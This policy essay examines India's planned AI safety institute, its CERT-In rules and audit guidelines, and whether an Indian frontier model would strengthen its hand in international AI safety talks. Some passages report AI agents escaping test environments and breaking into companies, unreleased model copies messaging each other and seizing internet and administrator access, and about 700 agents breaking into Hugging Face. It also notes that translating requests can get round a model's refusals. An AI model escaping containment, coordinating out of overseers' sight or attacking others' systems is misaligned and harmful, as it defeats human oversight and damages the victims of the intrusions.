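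The Indian institute's legal form may matter least. The UK institute belongs to a government department and has no statute of its own. MeitY can also create a body quickly when it wants to, as it did in 2026 with the AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial group to coordinate AI policy. Permanent staff matter more, because a university team with a research grant can't easily drop its work to test a model due for release in two weeks.

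### Comparison with the UK institute

The Indian institute has no separate public budget, but the mission's budget gives some idea of the scale. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹10,371.92 crore for the mission over five years, of which ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million), or 0.2 per cent, was for Safe and Trusted AI. For 2025–26 alone the government allocated ₹2,000 crore to the mission, according to CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*. That is almost 100 times the safety allocation for all five years.

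Britain initially committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, and by 2025 was spending about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. That annual spending is 38 times India's safety allocation for five years. Researchers cost less in India, and the Indian government may have added money since 2024, but neither is likely to close so large a gap.

| | UK AI Security Institute | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
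|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with leading developers, sometimes before release | No agreement with a developer known |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | No figure published |
| Spending | About £66 million a year | Share of ₹20.46 crore over five years, as approved in 2024 |
| Published results | Reports on named models, research papers, free testing software | None known under its own name; MeitY published Inspect India Evals |
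| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The UK institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, because a developer can refuse to hand over a model or release it before the tests are finished. The institute's influence comes from its expertise, which gives developers useful findings about their own models. Some of those findings draw on secret government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. An Indian institute without that expertise would have less to offer OpenAI or Anthropic, though it could offer something else, such as tests in languages their own staff don't speak.

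India has gained access to one restricted frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, but through its cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In). CERT-In is part of MeitY and responds to attacks on Indian networks. Anthropic offers Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations because it is so good at finding flaws in software. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government was negotiating for access with Anthropic and American officials, and called US export restrictions a hurdle. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes a "war room" where CERT-In practised in the meantime with other models, which had an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

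CERT-In got access to Mythos by early November. Officials said they would send material to the model slowly, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The agency will mainly use Mythos to look for flaws in Indian software, not to test whether the model is dangerous, though it plans to start by studying the model's abilities and risks. Its staff will therefore learn what a strong cyber model can do and could share this with the institute.

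### The international network

India does not appear to belong to the international network of safety institutes. The confusion about its membership comes from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which proposed the network. At the summit, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement on cooperating over AI safety. Signing the statement didn't make a country a member of the network, but Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* refers to the statement and then discusses India's role "as part of this global network".

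The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India was not a member then, or in December 2025, when the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. There seems to have been no announcement since that India has joined. Having an incomplete institute need not have kept India out, because Kenya joined without a testing body like Britain's.

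Membership would benefit both India and the network. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers in India. The network did this without an Indian institute, but testing in 22 Indian languages would be much harder without one. India would get tested methods that would otherwise take it years to develop.

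### What the state can require of a developer now

India's main national AI policy, the India AI Governance Guidelines, is not binding. MeitY published the guidelines on November 5, 2025 and presented them again at its AI summit the following February. They contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. In December 2025 the government told parliament that existing laws and sectoral regulators could deal with most risks, and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government pointed to the Information Technology Act and data-protection law in particular.

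Those laws mostly deal with what people do with a model. For example, rules under the Information Technology Act require social media platforms to remove deepfakes and misinformation promptly, as New India Samachar describes. The rules apply to a fake video of a politician, but not to the decision to release the model that made it.

The strongest duty that already applies to AI developers is to report cyber incidents. In April 2022 CERT-In issued binding directions under section 70B of the Act. Companies must report listed kinds of incident, including attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. They must also keep system logs for 180 days. Failing to comply is a criminal offence.

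In September 2026 a journalist asked ministry officials whether they would tighten these rules, after AI agents had escaped their developers' test environments and broken into other companies' computers. The officials replied that the existing duty already covered such incidents and that they were tightening the norms, the timeframe and the content of reports, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On October 15 CERT-In warned Indian organisations about agents that had strayed out of safety tests and others run by criminals. Both kinds of agent had exploited old, well-known security gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026).

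CERT-In went further on November 4 with guidelines for AI security audits. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), an organisation rates each of its AI systems as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The rating depends on how severe an incident would be, how independently the system acts, how sensitive the data are, and whether the damage could be reversed. The rating determines how deep, frequent and independent the audits must be. Audits cover nine domains, including data quality, privacy, bias, explainability and the management of model risk. Companies must also be able to trace training data, prompts and changes to the system.

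Small firms and startups get no exemption for systems in the two highest tiers. But Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that CERT-In cited no legal provision for the guidelines and set no starting date or penalty. The two most concrete demands, six-hour reporting and 180 days of logs, have legal force anyway because they repeat the 2022 directions, but the audit requirement may not.

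### Whether any of this reaches dangerous capabilities before release

Incident reporting comes closest, but it has two gaps. The first is that, on an ordinary reading, discovering a dangerous capability is not an incident. If Sarvam found during private tests that its new model could plan an attack on a power grid, it would have nothing to report because no attack had taken place. It could publish the weights the next day without telling CERT-In.

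The second gap is that the six hours start when the company notices the incident, so the deadline does little if nobody is monitoring the model. Ravindran and Joshi describe the worst case of summer 2026, in which copies of an unreleased model left one another messages on an internal server. During a training run, the copies gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and the developer noticed only when they crashed the server. In a later test, about 700 agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. It took the developer about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to understand fully what had happened.

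The audit guidelines might help with both problems, because they call for continuous monitoring and managing model risk. An auditor could read this as requiring dangerous-capability tests. But the guidelines are for all kinds of organisations that use AI, including banks and hospitals, and checking a bank's chatbot for privacy doesn't require expertise in biological weapons.

India once tried to control releases directly. On March 1, 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement and asked for warning labels instead. The order dealt more with unlawful content, bias and election interference than with dangerous capabilities, and its legal basis was doubtful. Still, the ministry has shown that it is willing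 to demand approval before release, and to back down when Indian companies complain.

The government also has influence as a funder and customer. It could refuse subsidised computing power to developers that don't submit their models for testing. The IndiaAI Mission has signed up more than 38,000 graphics processors and in October was seeking another 10,000, including 3,000 for the government's own use. Vaishnaw also plans to let only companies on an approved list bid for government AI projects. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the list is meant to make sure departments use AI safely. The government could make testing before release a condition of joining it.

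Such conditions would need no new law, and they suit a country where one company has most of the private money and depends partly on the state. They would work less well in the leading case, because a developer that could raise billions of dollars abroad would no longer need the subsidy. Sarvam's subsidised access has already ended.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Covers a dangerous capability found before release? |
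|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | No | Only as advice |
| CERT-In directions, April 2022 | Yes | Only if an incident occurs |
| CERT-In audit guidelines, November 2026 | Unclear | Possibly, if auditors test for it |
| Rules on deepfakes and misinformation | On platforms | No |
| Conditions on computing power and contracts | Only by agreement | Could do, but no such condition is known |

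### The delayed consultation paper

New regulation might fill the gap. On October 8, 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said that a law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, and that industry would have to do most of the work. On October 23 he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes calls this a change from the government's position in December 2025 and notes that he gave no reason for it.

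The consultation paper had not appeared by December 6, a month after the deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models. If that is the real reason, officials may be adding material on frontier models to a paper that originally focused on other topics. In October, Vaishnaw had described its main subject as "safety related to AI use" and put much of the emphasis on deepfakes and skills, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

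The ministry generally prefers sectoral rules. In November its officials supported a draft from the telecom regulator that would require phone companies to set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents. They argued that the risks are much larger in critical infrastructure, and that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". Sectoral rules are sensible for most uses of AI, but they leave nobody responsible for a general-purpose model, because it belongs to no sector until someone uses it.

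Even a good consultation paper would not lead to a law soon, because the ministry would still have to collect comments, write a bill and get it through parliament. India's data-protection law passed in August 2023, more than five years after the first official draft, and the government took another two years to issue the detailed rules. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model is due by the end of January 2027, probably before any such law could pass.

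Indian experts disagree about how much law is needed. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a testing company, told Business Standard that he wanted an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thought this would burden startups for little benefit, because India mostly uses models that others have trained. He would make rules binding where companies use AI for decisions about jobs, credit or public services. He would leave model developers to voluntary standards, except for an Indian lab that "trains at frontier scale".

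If India stays on its present path, Mangalwedhe's position seems more reasonable. His exception is harder to apply than it sounds, because India doesn't require developers to report large training runs. The government would know about a run on subsidised processors, but perhaps not about one in a private data centre abroad. Parliament would also need to pass the law before the run began, when the lab still looked like a follower.

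### Local harms or frontier risks

Supporters of an India-centred institute want it to do work that other institutes don't. Tech Policy Press argues that it should concentrate on domestic needs, promote safety measures suited to developing economies, and act as a bridge between rich and poor countries. No foreign institute is likely to study how models treat caste, or whether they help with fraud involving Indian payment systems. These harms affect people now, and studying them doesn't require permission from an American company. With a few million dollars, India could lead the world in this work, whereas the same money spent on frontier testing could only duplicate a small part of what the UK institute does.

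Local harms and frontier risks also overlap, since translating a dangerous request can get round a model's refusals. An institute that is good at Indian languages could test the world's best models for this weakness, and leading developers would have a reason to cooperate because they can't do it well themselves. Such testing is probably the most valuable contribution India could make to frontier safety without a frontier model of its own.

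Critics reply that the institute lacks the capacity to handle frontier risks and will need it sooner than the government expects. Ministry officials said in September that India was "not at the frontier end" and had no reason to pause its research. That was true of India's existing models, but Sarvam had announced its trillion-parameter model two months earlier. Foreign models also expose India to frontier risks, whatever Indian developers do, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could as easily have broken into an Indian hospital.

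Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the Governance Guidelines. He and Joshi consider the guidelines well designed but say that India still lacks "an operational layer" of experts whose daily work is to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently. They also want incident reporting to be mandatory. Mangalwedhe, despite his doubts about regulation, likewise told Business Standard that India needs the ability to test AI systems independently more than it needs another set of principles.

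### Mayank Vatsa's complaint

At the conference where Shrivastava counted the 13 projects, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who studies AI, complained that India had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark", Business Standard reported. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models.

Taken literally, this is wrong. MeitY had published Inspect India Evals three months earlier. In 2024 researchers led by a group at IIT Bombay released IndiBias, which tests language models for stereotypes about caste, religion, gender and other characteristics in English and Hindi. In 2025 Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras released IndiCASA, another test of social bias in the Indian context. If bias counts as a safety problem, as it does in the Governance Guidelines, India has produced several safety benchmarks.

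Vatsa may have meant something narrower. He added that scientific models don't use benchmarks developed independently in India. This is nearly true of the leading developers, whose model reports rely mostly on American and British tests. Inspect India Evals runs on British software, so it is not fully independent either. The Indian benchmarks named above cover bias, jailbreaks and public services, but there seems to be no widely used Indian test of whether a model could help with biological weapons, carry out a cyberattack or evade control.

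This narrower complaint is fair, but it isn't obvious that India should respond by writing its own tests. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network works equally well in Bengaluru and London. India would gain more by running existing cyber and biology tests competently and writing new ones only where language or local conditions affect the results.

### What the institute could test in each case

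If Indian AI development stays on its present path, the institute could do most of what is needed almost immediately. The main Indian models are open-weight or available through paid services, so it needs no special access to test them. The useful tests concern jailbreaks, fraud, voice cloning and bias in Indian languages. The institute's hub-and-spoke design suits these tests because universities in different states have speakers of different languages.

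Such tests would be cheap even at a proper scale. To estimate a model's refusal rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs at most

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

conversations, if they are a random sample of the attacks that matter. For 22 languages this comes to 8,470. If a native speaker takes three minutes to check each one, the work takes about 19 hours per language. The 50 samples that MeitY recommended in July would give a margin of about 14 points, which is enough to find a serious weakness but not to rank similar models. The institute could repeat the whole exercise for every major release, including silent updates like Sarvam's in November.

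In the follower case, the institute would have to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before its developer published the weights. The government would have enough computing power for this, since it plans to acquire 3,000 processors for its own use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model and 16 could run it comfortably. Training a version for misuse, as OpenAI did with its open model, would take more processors, but still a small fraction of the 3,000.

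Qualified staff and access to model weights would be harder to arrange. CERT-In already has staff who look for flaws in software, and since November it has been able to see what a leading cyber model does, so it could run the cyber tests with the institute. The institute would need specialists with security clearance for the biology tests, perhaps from defence or public health laboratories, and none of the 13 projects seems to involve them. It would also need the weights several weeks before release. No law would require Sarvam to provide them, but the company might agree in return for computing power or a place on the approved list. The institute could at least borrow methods that other institutes have already used on models of similar strength.

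The institute could not handle the leading case in anything like its present form. It would have to test unreleased models during training and would sometimes have to invent the tests. Universities are poorly suited to this work because their networks are seldom secure enough to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services. The hub would need its own secure computers and several dozen permanent specialists, many of whom the developer would also be trying to hire. Britain started with £100 million and a group of experienced researchers from leading AI companies, and it still took about a year to publish its first detailed pre-release test of a named frontier model. India would need to begin preparing well before an Indian developer reached the frontier.

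## Whether a frontier model would give India more influence in safety negotiations

In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission objected to the United States and China discussing AI safety without other countries. The two governments had agreed the month before to hold regular talks. Business Standard reported that Shrivastava called India "one of the leaders of Global South" and wanted it to take part in any consultation that leads to regulations. The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

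An Indian frontier model might seem the obvious way to strengthen that demand. The argument has three premises:

1. States with frontier models set the terms of international safety rules.
2. An Indian frontier model would put India among those states.
3. India would use its position to shape the safety rules.

### Four kinds of influence

People use "influence" for at least four things, and a country can have one without the others:

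- An invitation lets a country's officials attend a meeting and speak.
- Setting the agenda means deciding what the meeting discusses.
- Changing the text means getting words into an agreement, or keeping them out, when others want something else.
- Blocking means preventing an agreement or making it pointless.

A country can block an agreement because the rules require its consent, or because the agreement wouldn't work without it. In 1996 India tried to stop the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by withholding its consent at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member must agree. Other governments took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only after all 44 listed countries ratify it, and India is on the list because it had nuclear reactors. India has never signed the treaty, several other listed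 countries haven't ratified it, and it is still not in force. India's technical capability gave it lasting power to block the treaty only because the negotiators had made entry into force depend on countries with reactors.

### The US–China talks

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The best Chinese models were then roughly a year behind the American ones by most estimates. American officials evidently thought China important enough to talk to before any Chinese developer was near the frontier.

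In May 2026, after President Trump visited China, the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin a formal dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, justified the dialogue by saying the two countries should work together as "two major AI powers" (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This is close to an official statement of the first premise. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, while Beijing was courting other countries with open models.

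At that month's summit in Washington, the U.S. and China agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese announcement still uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the official announcements. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

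By late October the US and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

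These talks partly support the first premise, because the two governments whose companies make most of the world's best models chose the subjects and participants, while India could only complain. But it is hard to tell how much the models mattered. The United States and China are also the two largest economies and nuclear-armed military rivals, so they would have reason to discuss the military use of AI even if a third country made the best models. France has Mistral and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet neither France nor Britain is in the dialogue. Their absence doesn't show whether a country with its own company at the frontier would be included, since Mistral is behind the frontier and DeepMind belongs to an American company.

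The talks have also produced almost no safety rules, and they don't require any developer to test a model, delay a release or report an incident. The European Union has gone much further without a frontier developer of its own. Its AI Act applies to American companies that want to sell there, so a large market can give a government power over developers in other countries.

The first premise is strongest for the power to block an agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump publicly rejected global AI regulation at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A worldwide agreement on frontier models would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are. India currently has no comparable power, because such an agreement would lose almost nothing if India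 stayed out.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. India is a G20 member, so its delegation should be at the summit but not in that meeting. This could still change, since Brookings treats the choice of participants and the expansion to wider international cooperation as open issues.

### India's part in the earlier summits

India has attended the main international AI summits since they began in 2023. The counts in this table come from Singh and colleagues.

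| Summit | References to "safety" in the main declaration | India's part | Notable absences from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | Signed | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Signed only the ministers' statement | China, Russia, India |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | Co-chaired and signed | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | Hosted and signed | None of these countries |

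At Bletchley, Indian officials discussed both the risks and the benefits of frontier AI. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, report that India called for a shared understanding of those risks and for wider international collaboration. Twenty-eight countries supported the declaration, and most of them had no leading AI developer. India's inclusion shows that its support was wanted, but it doesn't show that India shaped the text.

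The Seoul summit produced separate documents for leaders and ministers. Ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration, while India joined only the ministers' statement. Its signatories agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including criteria for when a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards.

India's lack of a frontier model can't by itself explain its absence from the leaders' declaration, since Italy, Australia and Singapore joined without one. The summit also fell during an Indian general election, and it is unclear whether the hosts invited Prime Minister Modi to the leaders' session. India did sign the document that dealt more directly with severe risks. This is good evidence that the government can accept language about catastrophic harm, although there seems to be no public evidence that Indian officials wrote any of it.

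### The New Delhi declaration

India had much more control in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth summit. Indian officials organised the discussions around people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups, only one of which was about safety. Singh and colleagues describe this as a deliberate shift in focus from how to govern frontier models to how poorer countries could use AI.

The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 endorsing countries when the declaration came out, the official copy lists 87, and Singh and colleagues give 92 in April. Some countries probably joined later. All the counts also include two international organisations, which the official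 copy names as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

This was a considerable achievement for a country without a frontier model. In *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Rai takes it as a sign that India wants to be a "rule-shaper" and not just a large market. It isn't unusual for a country without a frontier model to host a summit. Britain, South Korea, France and India held the first four, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will hold the next two. None of the six has its own frontier developer, unless DeepMind counts as British.

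The declaration's content is much less impressive, and it does not require any government to do anything. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) never uses the words "safe", "safety" or "risk", although Rai describes it as a commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. In most of the other sections, the signatories "take note" of projects such as a platform for sharing successful uses of AI.

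The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials sent to European delegations on February 10, is almost identical to the final version, so the heads of government did not remove "safety" at the last minute. The later changes mostly correct grammar. Officials had already revised that draft at least once, so the important bargaining probably took place earlier and out of public view.

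It is therefore uncertain who wanted the word "safety" removed. Indian officials don't seem to avoid it. They called their working group "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an AI Safety Commons, which seems to have become the "Trusted AI Commons" in the declaration. The American government, however, had refused to sign the Paris text and had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. A likely explanation is that India accepted or anticipated the change to get an American signature.

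If India left safety out of the declaration to satisfy a state with frontier models, the declaration shows that a host can choose the subjects but such a state still limits what the text contains. That would support the first premise, that frontier models give a state influence in negotiations. If India left safety out for its own reasons, it had real influence over the text and used it to weaken the safety content. Neither explanation suggests that India would have pushed through stronger safety rules if it had had a better model.

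Singh and colleagues give a more favourable account. They argue that India balanced very different national approaches and broadened the discussion to include the security implications of AI. They also think later hosts will find it hard to abandon the concerns of developing countries. Getting the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom to sign the same document has some value because it keeps them in a common forum. But it is easier to get 92 signatures for a document that requires nothing of its signatories. A better test of India's lasting influence will be whether its priorities survive at the Geneva summit in 2027, when Switzerland sets the agenda.

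### The United Nations and BRICS

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members include Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, but members serve as individuals, so he doesn't represent the Indian government. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 even though the United States voted against it. A state with frontier models can't easily block decisions in a body where each country has one vote, though it can ignore them.

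The first dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and received the panel's first assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, according to *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The next session will be in New York in May 2027. Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister who led the Indian delegation, called for human oversight, protection of human rights and more help for developing countries, and described the UN as the right place to build consensus (*India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026)). He also spoke of a "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive" future for AI (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)).

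India's support for the UN makes sense because India is outside the US–China talks. Every UN member can attend the UN dialogue, and developing countries are in the majority. But the dialogue can't compel any government or company to act. An Indian frontier model would add little to India's formal rights there, because India already has the same vote as the United States.

In 2026, India also chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. Its members must all agree on joint declarations. AI was one of the main topics of the declaration they adopted in New Delhi in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development.

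As chair of BRICS, India could draft the text, and as a member it could refuse to sign. It used these powers in a group that includes China, one of the two leading AI states, again without having a frontier model. But China could also refuse to sign, and a BRICS agreement would not bind any leading American developer.

### India's nuclear history

The second premise is that other states would treat India differently once it had a frontier model. India's nuclear programme can help test this, because India developed a powerful technology after other states had written rules to limit its spread.

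India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to tighten their controls. India's new capability therefore led other states to write stricter rules without India.

After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States and several other countries imposed sanctions. Relations then improved, partly because American officials wanted a stronger partner in Asia. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on civilian nuclear cooperation. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept international inspections of the civilian ones, continue its pause on testing and follow the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).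 In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the NSG exempted India from its ban on most nuclear sales to countries without full inspections.

India later joined three other groups that coordinate export controls, but it is still outside the NSG:

| Group | What it controls | India's status | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and technology | Exemption in 2008; applied to join in 2016, still outside | Yes |
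| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and related technology | Joined in June 2016 | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Joined in December 2017 | No |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological materials | Joined in January 2018 | No |

All four groups decide by consensus. China accounts for much of the difference (see the last column), because it has opposed Indian membership of the NSG and had no vote in the other three. China's stated objection is that India hasn't signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India can't join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty reserves that status for countries that tested before 1967.

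This history gives the second premise only limited support, because nuclear capability may have been necessary for India's exemption but clearly wasn't enough. India got the exemption 34 years after its first test, and it also needed an American sponsor and a record of restraint. Pakistan also tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but never got an exemption, partly because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its programme, had sold nuclear technology abroad.

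India promised to follow guidelines that other governments had drafted, and the exemption did not let it rewrite them. After 2016, it gained more say in the three groups it joined, where it can now help block changes. This suggests that other governments might admit India to an AI forum in return for accepting the existing rules, and let it influence only later ones.

China would again be a serious obstacle. American support helped India enter groups where China had no vote, but China is one of the two parties to the US–China dialogue. Chinese officials might refuse to admit an Indian delegation, or insist on bringing in a partner of their own. Even in the leading case, India would probably find it easier to get regular consultations with Washington than a seat in those talks.

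The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in two ways. A country that can build nuclear weapons usually keeps that ability for decades, but an AI developer can fall from leader to follower within a year. India would therefore need to keep producing strong models to have lasting influence. An AI model is also mainly a commercial product, and in India a private company would probably own it. The government could not promise restraint on that company's behalf without laws or contracts that it doesn't yet have.

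Other states might react more kindly to an Indian AI model than they did to India's nuclear bomb. No AI treaty reserves frontier models for a fixed group of countries, and the United States already works with India on AI supply chains. However, an AI model can spread much faster than nuclear technology. If Sarvam published a model's weights, nobody could recover them, whereas India could keep its plutonium under guard. A government that wanted to limit dangerous capabilities might therefore consult India well before India had a record of restraint comparable to its nuclear record in 2008.

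Other governments would have less reason to do this in the follower case. They could already expect similar open models from Mistral or Chinese developers, so India's consent would matter mainly if its model was unusually good at something dangerous.

### Whether skill in testing can replace a model

Britain and Singapore have gained influence by being good at testing and organising. Besides testing models, the UK institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that many governments use. This work helps determine which risks diplomats discuss and what evidence they have.

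Singapore led the international network's multilingual tests and brought researchers together to write the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of priorities for AI safety research. This was a small achievement compared with a treaty, but the contributors included researchers from institutions in both main rival countries, the United States and China.

Testing is also cheaper than building a frontier model. The UK institute's annual budget of about $88 million is roughly a quarter of what Sarvam had raised in 2026 by late October, and Sarvam is still far from the frontier. The Indian institute, which the government hasn't formally set up, could build a reputation for testing in Indian languages long before an Indian company could match OpenAI.

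Skill only partly explains Britain's and Singapore's influence. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States, and many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. India would struggle to match that while its border dispute with China continues, and Chinese officials might not trust Indian testers even if they were excellent.

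Good testing can bring a country invitations and influence over technical texts, but not the power to block an agreement. When Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, 58 other countries went ahead without it. Britain and Singapore are also outside the US–China dialogue. To join technical meetings, India would do better to invest in testing than in a frontier model. But a frontier model would give India bargaining power that testing can't, because an agreement to restrain frontier developers would be weaker if it left out an Indian one.

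### What India would ask for

The third premise needs evidence about India's aims, because a stronger negotiating position would help safety only if Indian officials used it for that purpose. Their statements in 2026 emphasised access to AI, economic development and languages. In June, after the American directive that cut off Anthropic's models, Indian officials asked Washington for continued access, as Seth reported, but did not ask the companies to make the models safer.

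| Indian priority | How it could help reduce catastrophic risk | How it could conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to computing power and models | Could persuade poorer countries to accept controls in return | Could spread dangerous capabilities |
| AI for economic development | Could pay for public institutions that also handle risk | Could make governments reluctant to delay useful models |
| Better performance and testing in more languages | Could expose ways round a model's refusals | Could make a model more useful to criminals if safety training lags behind |
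| Human oversight and prevention of misuse | Directly relevant if governments agree on tests or limits | None in principle |
| Voluntary measures | Could let companies start before laws are ready | Leaves companies free to stop when safety is expensive |

Access is the hardest priority to reconcile with controls on frontier models. A safety agreement might require developers to keep some weights secret or sell certain models only to approved customers. Anthropic has restricted customers' access to Mythos in this way, and India had to negotiate for months to get it. Indian officials could reasonably fear that other countries would use safety as an excuse to keep the best technology for themselves, especially given India's experience with nuclear export controls.

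Supporters of India's approach can reply that safety rules need the consent of countries that don't build frontier models. A government that gets no benefit from AI has little reason to police its data centres or stop companies from ignoring foreign rules. India could help negotiate a deal in which developing countries accept controls on the most dangerous models in exchange for computing power, testing tools and access to safer models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly agree not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. So far, however, India has asked for access in its main AI texts without specifying which controls developing countries would accept.

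Indian officials may also be taking frontier risk more seriously. According to Business Standard, in October Shrivastava cited Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and said there was a great need for regulation and guardrails. Foreign incidents, rather than progress by an Indian developer, prompted this concern. If such incidents continue, India might start asking for stronger safety rules while still on its present path.

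### The claim to speak for the Global South

Indian officials often present their country as a representative of developing countries, with some evidence. India helped the African Union become a permanent member of the G20 during its 2023 presidency of the group. In September 2026 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South governments during the UN General Assembly and said that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)). India also has long experience of providing digital identity and payment systems to a very large population on a limited budget.

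But other developing countries haven't chosen India to negotiate for them. The official copy of the New Delhi declaration lists all 27 EU members but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. It omits Nigeria and South Africa, which is in BRICS with India. A few of the absent countries may have endorsed the declaration later, and some may have stayed away for practical reasons, but support was still broader in Europe than in Africa. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's charter on access to AI resources, which was closer to India's priorities.

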